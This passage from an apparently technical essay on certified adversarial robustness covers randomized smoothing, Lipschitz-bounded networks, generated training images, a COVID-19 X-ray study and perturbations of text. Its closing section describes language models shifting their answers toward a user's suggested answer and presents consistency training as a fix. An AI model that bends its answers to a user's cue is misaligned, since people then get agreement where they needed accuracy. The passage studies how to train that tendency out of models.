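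A test on ImageNet should also cover ℓ2 attacks, since generated images made the ViT-B/16 less robust to them.

### What a certificate guarantees

All the robust accuracies reported so far depend on the attacks used to measure them. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within a certain radius of an input can change the classifier's prediction, so it also holds against future attacks.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently labels a cat as a dog can have a valid certificate for that label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and certifies at a given radius. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

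Generated images affect certificates only through training, because the certified radius depends on the trained network and the input. Bad samples or wrong pseudo-labels can shrink the radii and worsen the predictions, but they can't make a certificate false.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can provide certificates for almost any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified ℓ2 radius is

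$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.96 becomes 1.75. The formula works because noise blurs the classifier's decisions. Moving the input a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. The answer can't change until the two meet.

If σ is 0.25 and the two classes have probabilities of 96% and 4%, the radius is 0.25 × 1.75, or about 0.44. On CIFAR-10, this also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of 0.435. Covering 8/255 in the same way would take a radius of 1.74. With the same σ, the classifier would have to give the same answer on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies.

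No one can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates them from samples. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if the network gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80.

The underlying classifier must predict consistently under heavy noise. Stability training encourages this without using labels, so extra unlabeled images should help. When Carmon and colleagues added their 500,000 collected images, certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. Certified accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. An earlier ensemble designed for ℓ∞ certificates had nearly the same certified accuracy, 63.6%, but only 64.1% clean accuracy.

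Few labels were needed here too. With the extra images, 8,000 labels were enough to beat the certified accuracy of the baseline trained on all 50,000. The extra images were real photographs, however, so the experiment supports using unlabeled data in general but doesn't show how well generated images would work with smoothing.

### Certificates from limited sensitivity

Smoothing is slow because every prediction needs thousands of passes through the network. Hu, Leino and colleagues note in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) that researchers typically test smoothing methods on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

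A Lipschitz-bounded network provides a certificate in a single pass. Its Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast its class scores can change: if the input moves a distance r, the list of scores moves at most L·r. Under ℓ2 perturbations, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and a difference of 0.2 between the two scores, the radius is 0.141, or 36/255. This is a common test budget for such networks, and less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for adversarial training.

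Ordinary networks have Lipschitz constants too, but the known limits are usually too loose to be useful. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit for the whole network, so ten layers with a limit of 1.5 each give about 58. Lipschitz-bounded networks keep each layer's limit at or near 1. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a score difference of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, yet a perturbation of length 0.07 was enough to remove it. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

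Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained four such networks on 30% real images and 70% generated images, which came from the EDM samples of Wang and colleagues. The table compares the best version of each network with and without generated images on CIFAR-10. The first two networks certify against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and the other two against ℓ2 perturbations of 36/255.

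| Network | Certified accuracy, without → with | Clean accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 34.25% → 37.53% | 57.34% → 62.02% |
| SortNet | 39.72% → 41.78% | 53.38% → 54.75% |
| LOT | 64.53% → 69.05% | 77.21% → 81.42% |
| GloroNet | 65.21% → 68.12% | 79.33% → 80.28% |

The gains range from 2.1 to 4.5 points. Altstidl and colleagues estimate that a different random seed or slightly different settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the gains are probably real. Their largest reported gain is 5.28 points, but that comparison uses a SortNet without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to limit overfitting. The baseline with dropout was over three points better than the one without.

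On CIFAR-100, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%, but the same caution applies because the baseline again had no dropout. LOT's rose from 32.92% to 36.56% and GloroNet's from 36.41% to 38.90%.

Generated images helped most when the original network was much more accurate on its training images than on test images. This gap is easy to measure before generating any images. Removing dropout from SortNet widened the gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points. The removal hurt the network trained only on real images but slightly helped the one also trained on generated images. With enough generated images, the network could use its full capacity without overfitting.

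SortNet improved by certifying larger radii, while LOT's radii stayed about the same and its predictions became more accurate. There was almost no robust overfitting, since the best and last epochs never differed by more than half a percentage point in average certified accuracy. Increasing the number of samples from one million to ten million made little difference, but longer training helped consistently.

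### Later certified results and their limits

Hu and colleagues combined EDM samples with a larger Lipschitz-bounded network. They discarded the 20% of samples that a standard classifier scored lowest for the class each was meant to show. Their model reached 87.0% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 78.1% at 36/255 and 53.5% at 108/255.

The best earlier network in their comparison had reached 70.0% at 36/255. That network also used generated images, so the 8.1-point difference reflects changes to the network and training as well as better samples. Outside data also contributed slightly, because the classifier that filtered the samples had been pretrained on 940 million other images. Brau and colleagues credit generated data with up to 8 points in some of these experiments, but Altstidl and colleagues found a gain that large only on CIFAR-100, for the SortNet without dropout.

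We can't expect more data to close the gap to ordinary robust training. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% certified accuracy. At that rate, LOT's gain of 4.5 points is slightly less than one doubling would add, even though a million samples make the set 21 times as large. Generated images may carry much less new information than the images in that measurement, or the rate may not hold for a set this large.

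At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the experiments of Altstidl and colleagues is 41.78%, while the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Part of that difference arises because certified accuracy counts only predictions that are proven stable, and many others may be stable without a proof.

Robustness is even harder to certify on larger images. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) claims the first non-trivial certified accuracy on ImageNet from a deterministic method. Altstidl and colleagues still left ImageNet out because they considered such results too close to guessing.

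A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the reference code for GloRo, the training method behind GloroNet. Flaws in the code let a model appear certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which attacks succeeded. A common source of error is using a method that approaches a layer's true limit from below, because stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the radius. Methods that approach the limit from above avoid this problem.

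### Chest X-rays

Unlabeled data is useful for medical images because labeling them requires experts or laboratory tests. Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 in COVIDGR, a set of 852 chest X-rays, half of them positive. They used 80% of the set for training and took unlabeled images from CoronaHack, a separate set of 5,910 X-rays. These images were real, so the experiment did not test a medical image generator.

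The perturbation budget was ℓ∞ 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and the attack was 20 steps of PGD.

| Unlabeled X-rays used | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, chosen at random | 53% |
| 10%, chosen by k-means | 56% |
| 20%, chosen by k-means | 57% |
| All | 58% |

The results follow the same order as on CIFAR-10, but they are weak evidence. The test set has about 170 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of almost four points, and the difference between k-means and random selection is about five X-rays. Ghosh and colleagues show no result without unlabeled images, so it is unclear whether the extra X-rays helped. A classifier that gave the same answer for every patient would have 50% robust accuracy on this balanced set.

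The two collections also differ in class balance, with 73% positive images in CoronaHack. A labeller trained on fewer than 700 X-rays could easily learn differences between hospitals or scanners instead of signs of disease. Using the method in practice would require a larger test set from a separate hospital, with no patient in both the training and test data. A radiologist should also check that the altered images still support the same diagnosis, since some ordinary photographs no longer show their original class after a perturbation of 8/255.

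A generator trained on so few X-rays might also reproduce individual patients' images, which would add little variety and could expose private data. The nearest-neighbour test for copying is therefore more important for X-rays than for public photographs.

### Why text needs a different kind of perturbation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are separate symbols, so an attacker can't change one slightly, the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter.

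The number of word edits between two texts doesn't reliably measure how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" to "the film was good" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. The sensitivity penalty assumes that the correct answer stays the same throughout the perturbation budget, which can be false even when the budget is a single word.

The search for the worst perturbation must also change for text, because PGD moves each pixel a small step along the gradient, and no such step exists between two words. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has ten acceptable substitutes, the sentence has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions, far too many to try. A program can instead use gradients to alter the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network, but most of the altered lists do not correspond to real text.

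Text classifiers can still be certified against edits. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that limits how much a classifier's scores can change per edit, using an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. A single pass then certifies a number of edits. Certifying "the film was good" against one edit would be undesirable, because the classifier's prediction would stay the same when "not" was added.

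Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pose an extra difficulty. Their attention layers let each token weight the others, and the scores can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Applying the penalty to language models

The rest of the procedure has a direct counterpart in text. A language model can write the unlabeled examples, and a standard classifier can label them. The perturbation budget becomes a set of rewrites that should leave the answer unchanged, such as corrected spelling or a different greeting. Someone has to check these rewrites, because one that changes the meaning would train the classifier to ignore something important.

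Consistency training applies the same principle to a language model's own answers. It trains the model to give the same answer when a prompt includes an irrelevant cue, such as the user's guess at the answer. The target is the model's answer to the prompt without the cue, so the training needs no true labels.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 70% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the user suggests "no". The KL divergence between the two is

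$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.6}\approx 0.18.$$

The penalty is the same whether "yes" is right or wrong. As with images, the model therefore needs a separate source of accuracy to keep it from becoming consistently wrong.

A pixel budget covers every change up to a fixed size, but a list of cues covers only those its designers thought of, so a test should include kinds of cue that were absent from training. It should also include cues that ought to change the answer, such as a user correcting a date in the question, because a model trained too strongly for consistency might ignore them.
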